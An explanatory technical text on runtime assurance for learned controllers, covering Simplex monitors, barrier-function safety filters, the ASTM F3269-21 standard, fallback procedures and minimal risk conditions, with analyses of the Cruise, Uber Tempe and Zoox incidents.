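*The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the Simplex design to a process that deposits thin films from a gas. Crenshaw (2008) describes the design more generally as a way of combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. This combination also attracts people who build machines with neural networks.

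In the running example, the gesture classifier and its table of commands are the untrusted controller. The backup is a short program that brakes the drone to a hover. The monitor selects which of the two controls the motors, based on the drone's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle. Like a geofence, the monitor doesn't depend on whether the classifier classified the gesture correctly.

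### The recoverable set

The recoverable set contains the states from which the backup controller can still keep the machine safe. It is smaller than the set of safe states. For example, a drone flying at 5 m/s towards a wall 3 m away has not hit anything yet, but the backup controller can no longer prevent the collision.

For a drone flying straight at a wall, the edge of the set follows from the stopping distance. The distance to the wall, d, must satisfy

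d ≥ v·τ + v²/(2a)

At the drone's full 5 m/s, the right-hand side is the familiar 5.2 m, so the monitor must act when the drone is still that far from the wall. If it acts later, the drone hits the wall at the following speed:

| Distance when the monitor acts | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 5.2 m | Stops at the wall |
| 5.0 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 4.0 m | 2.6 m/s |
| 3.0 m | 3.6 m/s |
| 1.0 m or less | 5.0 m/s |

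If the monitor acts a distance s too late, the impact speed is √(2a·s), as long as the drone has begun to brake. Because of the square root, acting even 5 cm late causes an impact at more than 0.5 m/s.

A real monitor needs a larger margin because it checks the state only at intervals. If it checks ten times a second, the drone flies half a metre between checks, so a drone that is 5.3 m away at one check may be 4.8 m away at the next. The monitor has to test whether the drone will still be recoverable at the next check, which raises the threshold to 5.7 m.

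Like the geofence, the monitor has to allow for acceleration before the brakes take effect. Suppose a false "forward" command starts the drone from a hover 6 m from its operator. If the monitor applies the formula above to the drone's current speed, the drone hits the operator at 2.3 m/s. A monitor that allows for this acceleration brakes about a tenth of a second earlier, when the drone is 3.8 m away, and the drone stops just as it reaches the operator. The designer would add a margin to that distance.

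Machines with more complicated motion have no such short formula. Yang, Islam and colleagues find the recoverable set with barrier certificates, which are proofs that a machine starting inside a certain region under the backup controller never reaches an unsafe state. The switching logic samples the machine's state at each time step and selects the controller.

### Changing the command as little as possible

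A switch throws away the pilot's whole command, including any part that was harmless. A safety filter changes the command only as much as it must. It uses a barrier function h, which is positive inside the recoverable set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Of all the commands the motors can carry out, the filter picks the one closest to the request that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −γ·h

Here γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The inequality lets h fall quickly far from the edge, where h is large, but only slowly near the edge and not at all on it, so h never becomes negative.

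For the drone, a new command takes effect after 0.2 s, so let p and v be the distance to the wall and the speed predicted for that moment. The barrier function is the room left over after braking:

h = p − v²/(2a)

The distance p shrinks at the rate v, and the speed changes at the rate u, the acceleration towards the wall that the filter has to choose. This gives

dh/dt = −v − v·u/a

Putting this into the inequality and solving for u gives the largest acceleration that the filter can allow:

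u ≤ −a·(1 − γ·h/v)

At 5 m/s and 5.2 m from the wall, the drone will be 4.2 m away when the command takes effect, which is the distance it needs to stop. So h is zero, and the filter requires full braking, −3 m/s², at the same distance at which the switch would have acted. The table shows the limit at other distances, with γ set to 1 per second, for a drone still flying at 5 m/s when its sensors first detect the wall.

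| Distance from the wall | h | Largest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 15.2 m | 10 m | +3.0 m/s² |
| 10.2 m | 5 m | 0 |
| 7.2 m | 2 m | −1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 m | 0 | −3.0 m/s² |

If the classifier keeps commanding 5 m/s, the filter leaves the command unchanged until the drone is 10.2 m from the wall, then slows it gradually. With γ at 5 per second, the drone starts slowing at 6.2 m and brakes much harder. As γ increases, the filter behaves more like a switch. If the classifier commands diagonal flight, the filter slows only the motion toward the wall, and the drone moves along the wall. When there are several obstacles, the filter solves a small optimisation problem in every control cycle.

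If the false "forward" command continues indefinitely, the drone creeps up to the line where p is zero, so the designer should place that line some distance in front of the wall.

The method depends on choosing a suitable h. Suppose h is the distance to the wall, p, which must not become negative. The inequality then requires v ≤ γ·p. With γ at 1, a drone at 5 m/s may continue until it is 5 m from the wall. It must then brake at 5 m/s² to satisfy the inequality, but it can brake at no more than 3 m/s², so no available command will work. This choice of h makes the monitor intervene too late, just as switching at the boundary of safety does.

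### What ASTM F3269-21 requires

The main standard for this architecture in aviation is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21. ASTM is a standards organisation, and it wrote this document mainly for drones. It calls the untrusted part the complex function, which can be any hardware or software that nobody developed under accepted aerospace procedures, including a neural network. Around it the designer must build four trusted parts:

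| Part | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Check all incoming data for consistency, reject or correct invalid values, and report the accuracy and delay of what it passes on |
| Safety monitor | Watch the complex function, the aircraft or both continuously; detect that the aircraft is going to leave its safe state; select a recovery function in time |
| Switch | Take instructions only from the monitor; connect exactly one source to the aircraft at all times |
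| Recovery function | Use only trusted data, have an output ready when the monitor selects it, and keep the aircraft within its bounds |

ASTM distinguishes the predefined bounds, which the aircraft must never cross, from the trigger threshold at which the monitor acts. In the running example, the wall is the bound and 5.2 m is the threshold. The recovery region lies between them. If the backup can't bring the aircraft back from this region, it may have to stay in control for the rest of the flight. If the aircraft crosses the bound, the whole system has failed, even if the monitor detected the problem and the switch worked.

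The designer must also measure and account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The system may operate only where both a monitor and a recovery function are proven to work. A drone whose rangefinder works up to 4 m would fail this test at 5 m/s, because it would have to detect a wall 5.2 m away to stop in time. At 4 m/s it would travel 0.8 m during the delay and 2.7 m while braking, so it would stop within 3.5 m and pass if the monitor checks often enough.

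The standard lets the designer leave the complex function unproven because its output reaches the aircraft only through the switch. If the monitor, switch and recovery function all work, even the worst output the network could produce leaves the aircraft within its bounds. Safety then depends on the four trusted parts, which need more evidence the more severe a failure would be. The company can also update the network after certification with few changes to the approval.

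The unproven component that a monitor overrules can be a person instead of a network. In an appendix, ASTM describes the ground-collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16 fighters, which takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns it once the aircraft is clear. The pilot counts as unproven because even licensed pilots sometimes become disoriented or lose consciousness.

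The argument fails if the monitor depends on the network's output. If the monitor gets a person's position from the same perception classifier that guides the planner, that classifier becomes one of the trusted parts.

### A taxiing aircraft with a badly trained network

The aerospace company Collins built a demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, with support from DARPA, the US military's research agency. A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline of a runway or taxiway, and the steering followed this estimate. The network output a position, not a class, but the architecture would handle a classifier the same way.

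Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes four monitors. Three of them estimated the distance from the centreline without the network:

- A GPS monitor added up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. It was the preferred source.
- A vision monitor found the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It took over if GPS failed or became less accurate than the camera, and it could also reset the GPS position.
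- An inertial monitor added up measured accelerations, starting from the last good estimate. It ran only when the other two were unavailable.

The fourth monitor compared the network's input with its training data. It helped determine when the aircraft could resume after an intervention, but didn't trigger interventions itself.

A selector chose the estimate with the highest confidence, and a second program, the contingency manager, used that estimate to command normal speed, slow speed or a halt. The manager's commands depended on both the aircraft's current position and where it would stop. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs that the programs met them.

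To create the defects, the team deliberately trained the network badly. One version was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In the runs that Cofer presents, the monitors detected that the aircraft was straying, or was about to, and slowed or halted it before it left the pavement.

These runs show that the architecture can contain an error that lasts as long as the lighting that causes it, which no filter on the network's output could do. They don't establish a failure rate, and both defects were of the same kind. The monitors also had an easier task than those in many other machines, because runways don't move and the system had a database of them. A car in a construction zone may have nothing comparable. Cofer himself raises this as a potential problem, asking whether engineers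 can define monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the learned component.

The aircraft may still need the network even though GPS already gives its position, because a monitor can be less precise than the component it watches. To keep the wheels on a wide runway, the monitor only has to detect an error of several metres, while good steering needs much greater precision.

### Commands that are safe now and ruin the mission

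A monitor of this kind accepts any command that keeps the machine away from physical danger. A driverless car can obey every distance limit and still miss the last exit to its destination, or drive smoothly between the cones into a closed lane, as Waymo's cars did.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) adds the mission to the monitor's checks. A mission consists of checkpoints that the car must pass, regions it must avoid, a goal and a fuel budget. Before the car carries out a command, the monitor simulates several steps ahead. It rejects the command if the car would come too close to another vehicle or the road's edge, enter a forbidden region, or be left with too little fuel to finish the mission. After a rejection, the car follows its lane at reduced speed.

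The two researchers tested this in a simple highway simulator by injecting faults into the planner's commands, with 108 runs for each method. The car completed 44% of its missions without any monitor. It also completed 44% with a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety, which detected none of the mission faults. The mission-level monitor raised the completion rate to 73% and cut the share of runs with a forbidden region violation from 31% to 15%. In a smaller test with a learned driving policy, success rose from 28% to 75%.

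Another comparison shows that a mission, too, has something like a recoverable set. When the monitor checked the mission's rules only in the present state, it detected faults in 41% of runs, but the car completed no more missions than it did without a monitor. By the time a rule was broken, it was usually too late to repair the damage. The success rate was 52% when the monitor looked one step ahead and 72% when it looked four steps ahead.

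All 30 failures that Tsai and Hariri analysed occurred after the fallback had taken over, and 24 included a failure of ordinary driving safety. They attribute most of these to a fallback too weak for dense traffic. This is probably right, but it also reveals a gap in the monitor. The monitor checks that the car would remain safe while following the command, but not that the fallback could keep the car safe afterwards, which a proven recoverable set is meant to guarantee.

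The simulator also gave the monitor the location of every forbidden region. On a real freeway, the monitor would have the same difficulty with unmapped lane closures as a geofence.

### Needless switches

The opposite complaint is that monitors intervene when they don't have to. This happens partly because of how engineers compute the recoverable set. To prove that a backup is safe, a program encloses all the backup's possible paths in simple shapes, which are always somewhat too large. The excess grows with each step, so the program fails to prove that some safe states are safe, and the monitor has to treat them as dangerous.

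*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to enlarge the set of states from which the backup is proven to recover while the machine runs. When the untrusted controller heads for a state outside the set, a program tries to prove that the backup could recover from there. If it succeeds, it adds the state to the set, and the monitor no longer intervenes there. If it fails, it can search for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the set and add that sequence to the backup.

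The method was tested on simulated racing cars at Spielberg and Silverstone, with a backup that steers to the middle of the track and stops. The first lap required many new proofs, and each later lap required about 40. When each proof attempted to cover a small region, the program extended the set 2,945 times in seven and a half laps and the backup intervened 123 times. With regions four times as wide, the program needed only 803 extensions, but more proof attempts failed and the backup intervened 268 times.

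A check against the known set took about 10 milliseconds, and a new proof took just under a second. A drone at 5 m/s flies almost 5 m during a new proof, so its backup would have to take over while the proof ran. Searching for new backup commands took 4 hours for ten laps of Spielberg and 18 for Silverstone, and Maderbacher and colleagues recommend doing it in a simulator beforehand. Their simulated car changes speed instantly, so it has no braking distance. The proofs hold for that model, and a real car would need a more detailed one.

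Engineers can also design the backup to have a larger safe region. According to Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, existing methods neither try to maximize this region nor set a deadline for returning the machine to safety. Their method considers both.

Some caution is necessary, however. If the designer assumes that the drone can brake at only 2 m/s², the monitor acts at 7.3 m from the wall instead of 5.2 m, and in a room 10 m long the drone can never reach its full speed. But if a worn motor has reduced the braking to 2 m/s², a monitor that acts at 5.2 m lets the drone hit the wall at 2.9 m/s. A physical fault changes how the machine moves, so a recoverable set computed for the healthy machine may no longer be valid. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, addresses this weakness in the original design.

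A monitor can also switch back and forth between the untrusted controller and the backup. In another simulation by Maderbacher and colleagues, an untrusted controller kept filling a pair of water tanks. The backup closed the valve just before they overflowed, then the untrusted controller regained control and reopened it, and the two alternated rapidly with the tanks nearly full. The usual fix is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it. A drone's monitor could require a new gesture from the pilot before returning control, so that the same false "forward" doesn't send the drone toward the wall again.

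ASTM advises but does not require designers to prevent such rapid switching and to specify an acceptable rate of false alarms. The Collins team's slow-speed order served a similar purpose. It shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft halted less often on the runway, where a stationary aircraft is a hazard.

### What the rules accept

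ASTM lists F3269-21 as an active standard and presents runtime assurance as an alternative to proving a component safe at the design stage. A company that follows the standard still needs permission to fly. It has to write the requirements into its aircraft's specification, verify them and convince the aviation authority. When ASTM published the standard in 2021, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such components.

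An FAA employee co-wrote *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues' paper on the reasoning behind the revision, which suggests interest from the regulator but not approval. In 2020 Cofer still described it as a goal that the FAA would accept a monitor built to the standard as sufficient, so that a company could change the learned component without recertifying the whole vehicle.

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, also sets requirements for the network itself. Its machine learning guidelines contain numerous objectives that a developer must meet to gain certification, as He and Schumann explain in their work on a network that tracks a runway's centreline. He and Schumann combine evidence for these objectives with a runtime monitor. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Under EASA's approach, a monitor strengthens the case for a learned component,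 but the developer can't count on it to replace evidence about the training data and the network's performance.

*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) sets out how an applicant could argue for a neural controller behind a safety filter on a US military aircraft. It starts from the view that such a controller, as it stands, is difficult or impossible to certify under the military's airworthiness criteria. The argument gives certifiers something specific to examine, but it is not a certificate.

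Machinery rules concentrate on the parts that perform a safety function. Under ISO's 2025 robot standard, the function that slows a gesture-controlled arm near people would need a reliability grade, but the gesture network that picks the task probably would not. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, also focuses on safety functions, requiring an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. This requirement does not seem to cover a network that only chooses between shelves. It could cover a learned person detector that the monitor relies on, although lawyers may disagree about whether a network that no longer learns after installation counts as evolving.

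## Fallback procedures

A fallback procedure is what the machine does after a monitor takes control away from the classifier. The drone in the running example stops, which is usually harmless in mid-air. But a car that stops in a motorway lane can cause a crash, and if it moves off again to find a better place, it can hit something it failed to detect before.

A fallback consists of a trigger, a choice of manoeuvre, the manoeuvre itself and a return to normal control. If any of these steps uses the classifier now in doubt, the fallback can fail for the same reason normal control did.

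### What each fallback needs

When a drone's commands become doubtful, its autopilot can hover, land or fly home. Hovering requires a working position estimate and some battery charge, but not the camera that reads the pilot's gestures. Landing on the spot requires clear ground, and a drone that uses a camera to check for people below depends on a perception classifier again. Flying home requires a recorded take-off point and a clear route, so autopilots commonly climb to a set height first. Without the climb, the drone could hit its operator, because gesture pilots often stand near the take-off point.

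A robot arm's fallback is a protective stop. The controller either cuts the motors' power at once and lets the brakes hold the arm, or slows the arm under control and then cuts the power. Cutting the power at once depends on fewer parts, but the arm keeps moving until the brakes grip. Neither stop depends on which gesture the user made, but both can leave a hand trapped between the arm and the table, so people nearby need a way to push the arm back.

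A driverless car can stop in its lane, pull over, or ask a person in an operations centre for help. iTeh Standards (2024) summarises an ISO standard that sets minimum requirements for stopping in a traffic lane and on the shoulder. The standard does not cover how the car detects that it needs to stop.

| Fallback | What it needs | Does it use the doubted classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone hovers | Position estimate, battery charge | No |
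| Drone lands | Clear ground below | Only if a camera checks the ground |
| Drone flies home | Position estimate, take-off point, clear route, more charge | Usually not |
| Arm stops | Brakes that can hold the arm and its load | No |
| Car stops in lane | Brakes, and drivers behind who can stop too | Not for braking, but perhaps for following a bend |
| Car pulls over | A free space and a clear path to it | Yes |
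| Car asks a person | Radio link, free operator, usable images | Sometimes, to detect that it needs help |

The drone and the arm have an advantage over a car in fallback because they can stop without identifying the user's command, while a car needs information about the road before it can move.

### The minimal risk condition

A car's fallback should end in a state usually called the minimal risk condition. Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines it as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car can't continue its trip. The cause may be a breakdown, a failure of the driving software, or departure from the operational design domain.

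Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk in a "minimal risk condition" need not be minimal in any objective sense. For example, a car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway can meet the definition.

The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes two meanings of "minimal risk condition" that people often confuse. The attainable condition is the best the car can reach with whatever its driving software can still do. The expected condition is the one it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, ignoring the software's limits. Suppose a car with working brakes and steering is next to an empty shoulder, but its software can no longer locate the shoulder. The attainable condition is a stop in the lane, and the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder. A manufacturer that reports only that its car reached a minimal risk condition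 may be hiding that difference.

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It requires manufacturers to demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable safety risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, this is Regulation No. 185, and it covers cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles.

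Draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises uses the more modest phrase "mitigated risk condition". Under the guidance, the requirements specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how or where. The expected outcome is a full stop with the parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. Examples of stopping places include the lane, the shoulder, a place beyond the next motorway exit and the nearest parking space.

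This flexibility is reasonable, since no single manoeuvre suits every road, but it leaves the hardest decision to the manufacturer. It may also leave a gap in reporting. The draft included a duty to report failures to reach the condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE, the engineering society behind the original term, noted in April 2026 that this duty did not cover a car that stopped in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. The forum amended the fallback requirements again before adoption, so the gap may have narrowed.

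### Starting a fallback and ending it

The most dependable fallback triggers rely on simple measurements, such as whether the radio link has dropped, a program has frozen or a wheel is turning at the wrong speed. Low confidence is a weaker trigger, because a classifier can be very confident when it is wrong. A rule such as "stop if there is heavy smoke" is weaker still if the software has to recognise the smoke.

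Choosing a fallback manoeuvre can depend on more information than deciding to trigger one. To choose between stopping and pulling over, a car's software may use the type of fault, the car's position on the map and an estimate of what is nearby. Any of these can be wrong even when the software triggers the fallback correctly.

Something must decide when a fallback ends and normal control resumes. If the classifier can decide this alone, a single frame that looks normal may end the fallback while the fault is still present. A robot cell can instead require someone to press a reset button outside the arm's reach, and a drone can wait for a new gesture. Waymo's cars halted for stopped school buses but drove on too early, which shows the harm of letting another part of the software end a stop.

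### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

Cruise was General Motors' driverless taxi company. At about 9:29 pm, one of its empty cars and a human-driven Nissan were crossing Market Street in San Francisco side by side on a green light. A woman crossing against her signal had walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

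Cruise (2024) later published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, together with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent's timeline, to which Koopman added the moment when the remote staff connected, runs as follows:

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | The woman lands in the car's lane, about 6.5 m ahead |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering at 19.1 mph |
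| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | The car moves off to pull over |
| 3.8 s | The traction control registers a slipping wheel |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see the car pulling over |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

The car moved about 20 feet (6 m) with the woman beneath it, at up to 7.7 mph. It would have had to start braking as she landed in its lane to avoid hitting her, and Exponent doubts that a human driver could have done so. But Exponent also concludes that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on.

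The trigger worked. The software registered a collision and then had to choose a response. According to Cruise's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the choice depended on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was.

The software located the impact using the objects it had been tracking just before. Its tracking of the woman had become intermittent after the Nissan hit her. Just before the impact, the lidars (laser scanners) used for this tracking could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side impact. It rated this as less severe than a frontal impact, and its response was to stop in the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have triggered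 an emergency stop.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this response should have kept it still. But its map marked the edge of the lane incorrectly, and the software kept searching for an acceptable place.

Cruise's designers had programmed the software to treat anything other than a vehicle or another large object as a vulnerable road user after a collision, so the response at this stage was the same whether it labeled the woman an "unknown object" or a "pedestrian". But the choice of response still depended on classifying which side of the car had been hit, and that classification relied on the tracking that had just failed.

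When a classifier's output determines the fallback, a classification error can select the wrong one. These errors are likely to happen when they are most dangerous. A person who has just fallen under a bumper is hard to track, and that is when it is most important for the car to stay still. A classifier that correctly distinguished side from front impacts in 99% of ordinary collisions could still be wrong in most collisions where someone falls under the bumper.

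Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman calls such cases functional insufficiencies, in which everything runs as designed but the design can't handle the situation. He also points out that the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. It stopped because of a comparison of wheel speeds, which did not require recognizing a person. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them.

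California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise then recalled the collision software on 950 vehicles. In its report to NHTSA, Cruise said that with the update the car would have remained stationary on 2 October, but didn't explain how the new software determines whether to move. That decision still depends on a classification if the update only locates a person on the ground more accurately, but depends on it much less if the update keeps the car stationary whenever the location is uncertain.

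Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* quotes Cruise's estimate that, without the recall update, a similar collision could have recurred every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles when the crash happened.

### When the stop is the hazard

The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, but a stationary car can also be in the way. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas drove into heavy smoke from a fire. Crews were fighting it, but nobody had put out cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). It reversed out only with a remote operator's guidance, and the crew then blocked two of the three lanes with cones.

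Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no similar events. It recalled all 105 vehicles to improve their response to smoke. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that a week earlier the top US vehicle safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. A car that has reached its minimal risk condition is still a problem for firefighters if it is parked across their hoses.

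A stop can also endanger people behind the vehicle. In 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of Zoox cars that braked hard for no good reason. It linked the braking to four collisions, each involving a vulnerable road user such as a motorcyclist. Three of the collisions caused injuries. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) describes two situations Zoox identified. In one, the light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. In the other, a motorcycle or bicycle was approaching fast from behind, and the software wrongly predicted a collision and braked.

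Braking for a vehicle approaching from behind makes a collision more likely. NHTSA opened an investigation in December 2022 after three rear-end collisions in which a Cruise car had braked hard for a road user approaching quickly from behind. All three cars had a safety driver aboard, but the collisions still happened.

Suppose a car and a motorcycle behind it are both travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph), and the rider needs 1.5 s to react. If both vehicles brake at 8 m/s², the rider needs a gap of 15 × 1.5 = 22.5 m, the distance the motorcycle travels before it starts to slow. With a gap of 15 m, the motorcycle hits the stopped car at about 11 m/s.

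If the car brakes at only 3 m/s², a gap of 5.4 m is enough for the motorcycle behind to avoid hitting it. The car loses 4.5 m/s during the rider's reaction time, and the gap shrinks by 3.4 m. The motorcycle then slows 5 m/s² faster than the car, and the gap shrinks by another 2.0 m before the speeds match. Gentle braking is therefore much safer for the rider when the alarm is false, but if the alarm is true, the car needs 37.5 m to stop instead of 14 m.

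A designer can program the car to brake hard only when its range sensors detect something close ahead, and to slow gently when the software is just uncertain. This reduces the harm from false alarms, including those an attacker provokes to force a stop, but the car may brake too gently for an obstacle its range sensors miss.

### A stop that needs no classification

After any impact, a car could stay where it is. It would still have to detect the impact, but it wouldn't need to identify what it hit or on which side. This rule would have kept the Cruise car still, and engineers could test the rule completely.

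Under this rule, even a car that has only scraped a mirror stays in traffic until someone deals with it. The rule also ignores where the car is, so it would hold a car on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine. I would still accept a blocked lane after an impact, because moving the car again can be far worse. If the car's camera is merely dirty, pulling over will often be safer.

### A fixed order of fallbacks

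Cruise also had five degraded states for malfunctions, ranked by how much driving ability remained. In the mildest, the car finished its shift. In the next, it completed its trip under tighter limits and returned to the depot. In the last three, it pulled over, slowed gradually while steering away from places such as junctions, or stopped quickly in the lane.

A fixed series of fallback steps is easier to check than letting the system choose its response freely, because engineers can list the faults that lead to each step. Cruise defined its fallback states by latched failures, which are faults that stay on record even if a signal briefly looks normal.

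The fallback ladder ranked the car's remaining abilities but did not account for the dangers around it. On 2 October the car had no malfunction when it hit the woman, so the ladder did not require it to stay still. The mismatch in wheel speeds put the car into a degraded state only after her body had held back a wheel for long enough.

A drone can use a shorter fallback sequence, such as hovering for 20 seconds and then landing. This requires only a clock and the autopilot's own sensors, but a drone over a lake will land in the water.

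### A person's approval before the car moves

Koopman argues that the Cruise car should not have been able to move again without at least an override from the remote staff. It started moving about a twentieth of a second after stopping, far too soon for anyone to intervene. The staff connected within five seconds, and according to Cruise's investigation, one operator recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps". If the car had waited perhaps ten seconds, a person could probably have kept it still.

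Zoox has a partial version of this. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a separate system that detects impacts and alerts the company's remote staff, even if the main software is no longer tracking the person.

The main cost is staff. Suppose each of 1,000 cars sends one approval request every ten hours, and each request takes an operator two minutes to answer. Every hour there are then 100 requests, which take 200 minutes of work, enough to keep three or four operators busy. If a power cut darkens the traffic lights and 500 cars send requests at once, ten operators need 100 minutes to answer them all, and the waiting cars block the streets in the meantime.

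Remote operators also make mistakes, as one did with the school bus in Austin. An operator who sees only a short clip may approve a movement that someone standing beside the car would have stopped. Cruise's remote staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but according to Koopman, the company's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning.

Requiring approval only after an impact would keep requests infrequent, but the designer would still have to decide what the car does if nobody answers. A car that moves off after a time limit relies on its own software again, while one that keeps waiting may block the lane until a crew arrives.

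## Bounding errors in what the machine perceives

A car is driving along a street at 40 km/h when its software fails to detect a pedestrian ahead. The planner treats the road as clear and commands "continue at 40 km/h". It would issue the same command on an empty street, so all the limits described so far allow it. The command limiter leaves it unchanged because the speed is constant and below the cap. A decision filter accepts it because the perception classifier's output has been steady for seconds. The street is inside the geofence. If the monitor gets its obstacles from the same perception software, the pedestrian isn't among them, so it calculates that the car has plenty of room to stop. Nothing triggers a fallback.

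This is a common-cause failure, because one missed detection makes both the planner and the monitor fail. A designer can give the monitor its own way of detecting obstacles, or make it allow for a certain amount of error in the detections it receives.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to set out what the software did second by second. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, just under Uber's 45 mph limit for tests, on a route Uber had mapped in advance. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 s before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

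| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
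| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The changing labels did harm because the software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and usually treated the object as stationary. For about four seconds, it repeatedly discarded positions that together showed something moving towards the car's lane. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

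The software placed the woman in the car's path only 1.2 s before impact. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. When an emergency required harder or faster braking, the software suppressed braking for one second, partly because Uber worried that false alarms would cause hard stops and partly to let the operator take over. After that second, braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision, and the design didn't allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe. The software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, took the wheel 0.02 s before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

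The NTSB names the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as one of the contributing factors. But the braking limits, which were command limits of the kind described earlier, left the software little chance of saving the pedestrian. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from her when the suppression began. Full braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. But because braking could build up at no more than 5 m/s³, it would have taken 1.4 s to reach 7 m/s², so even without the one-second delay the car would have hit her at about 35 mph.

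After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³, and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. In Uber's simulation of the same scene, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the collision.

The car also had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which might have saved her, but Uber's design switched it off whenever Uber's own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system active. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. Uber later changed its radars' frequency and agreed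 with Volvo on which system should have priority, so both could run together.

### Why a second detector should be different

A second detector helps only if it detects people the first one misses. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. But if 5% of the first detector's misses have a cause that also makes the second miss, such as fog, both miss about one pedestrian in 20,000. Making either detector more accurate in clear weather would barely change that figure.

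Running several copies of one network on the same image adds almost no protection, because if one copy misses a person, they all do. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore combines a network with an entirely different kind of algorithm. It leaves Baidu's Apollo, a complete self-driving program, in control of the car and adds a safety layer that looks for obstacles in data from a lidar on the roof.

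Avoiding a collision requires detecting which parts of the road are occupied, but not identifying what occupies them, so the safety layer doesn't classify anything. Bansal and colleagues reduce the task to estimating each obstacle's distance and a line on the road that the car can't cross without hitting the obstacle. The software may underestimate the distance, since that only makes the car stop early, but how much it overestimates must be strictly limited.

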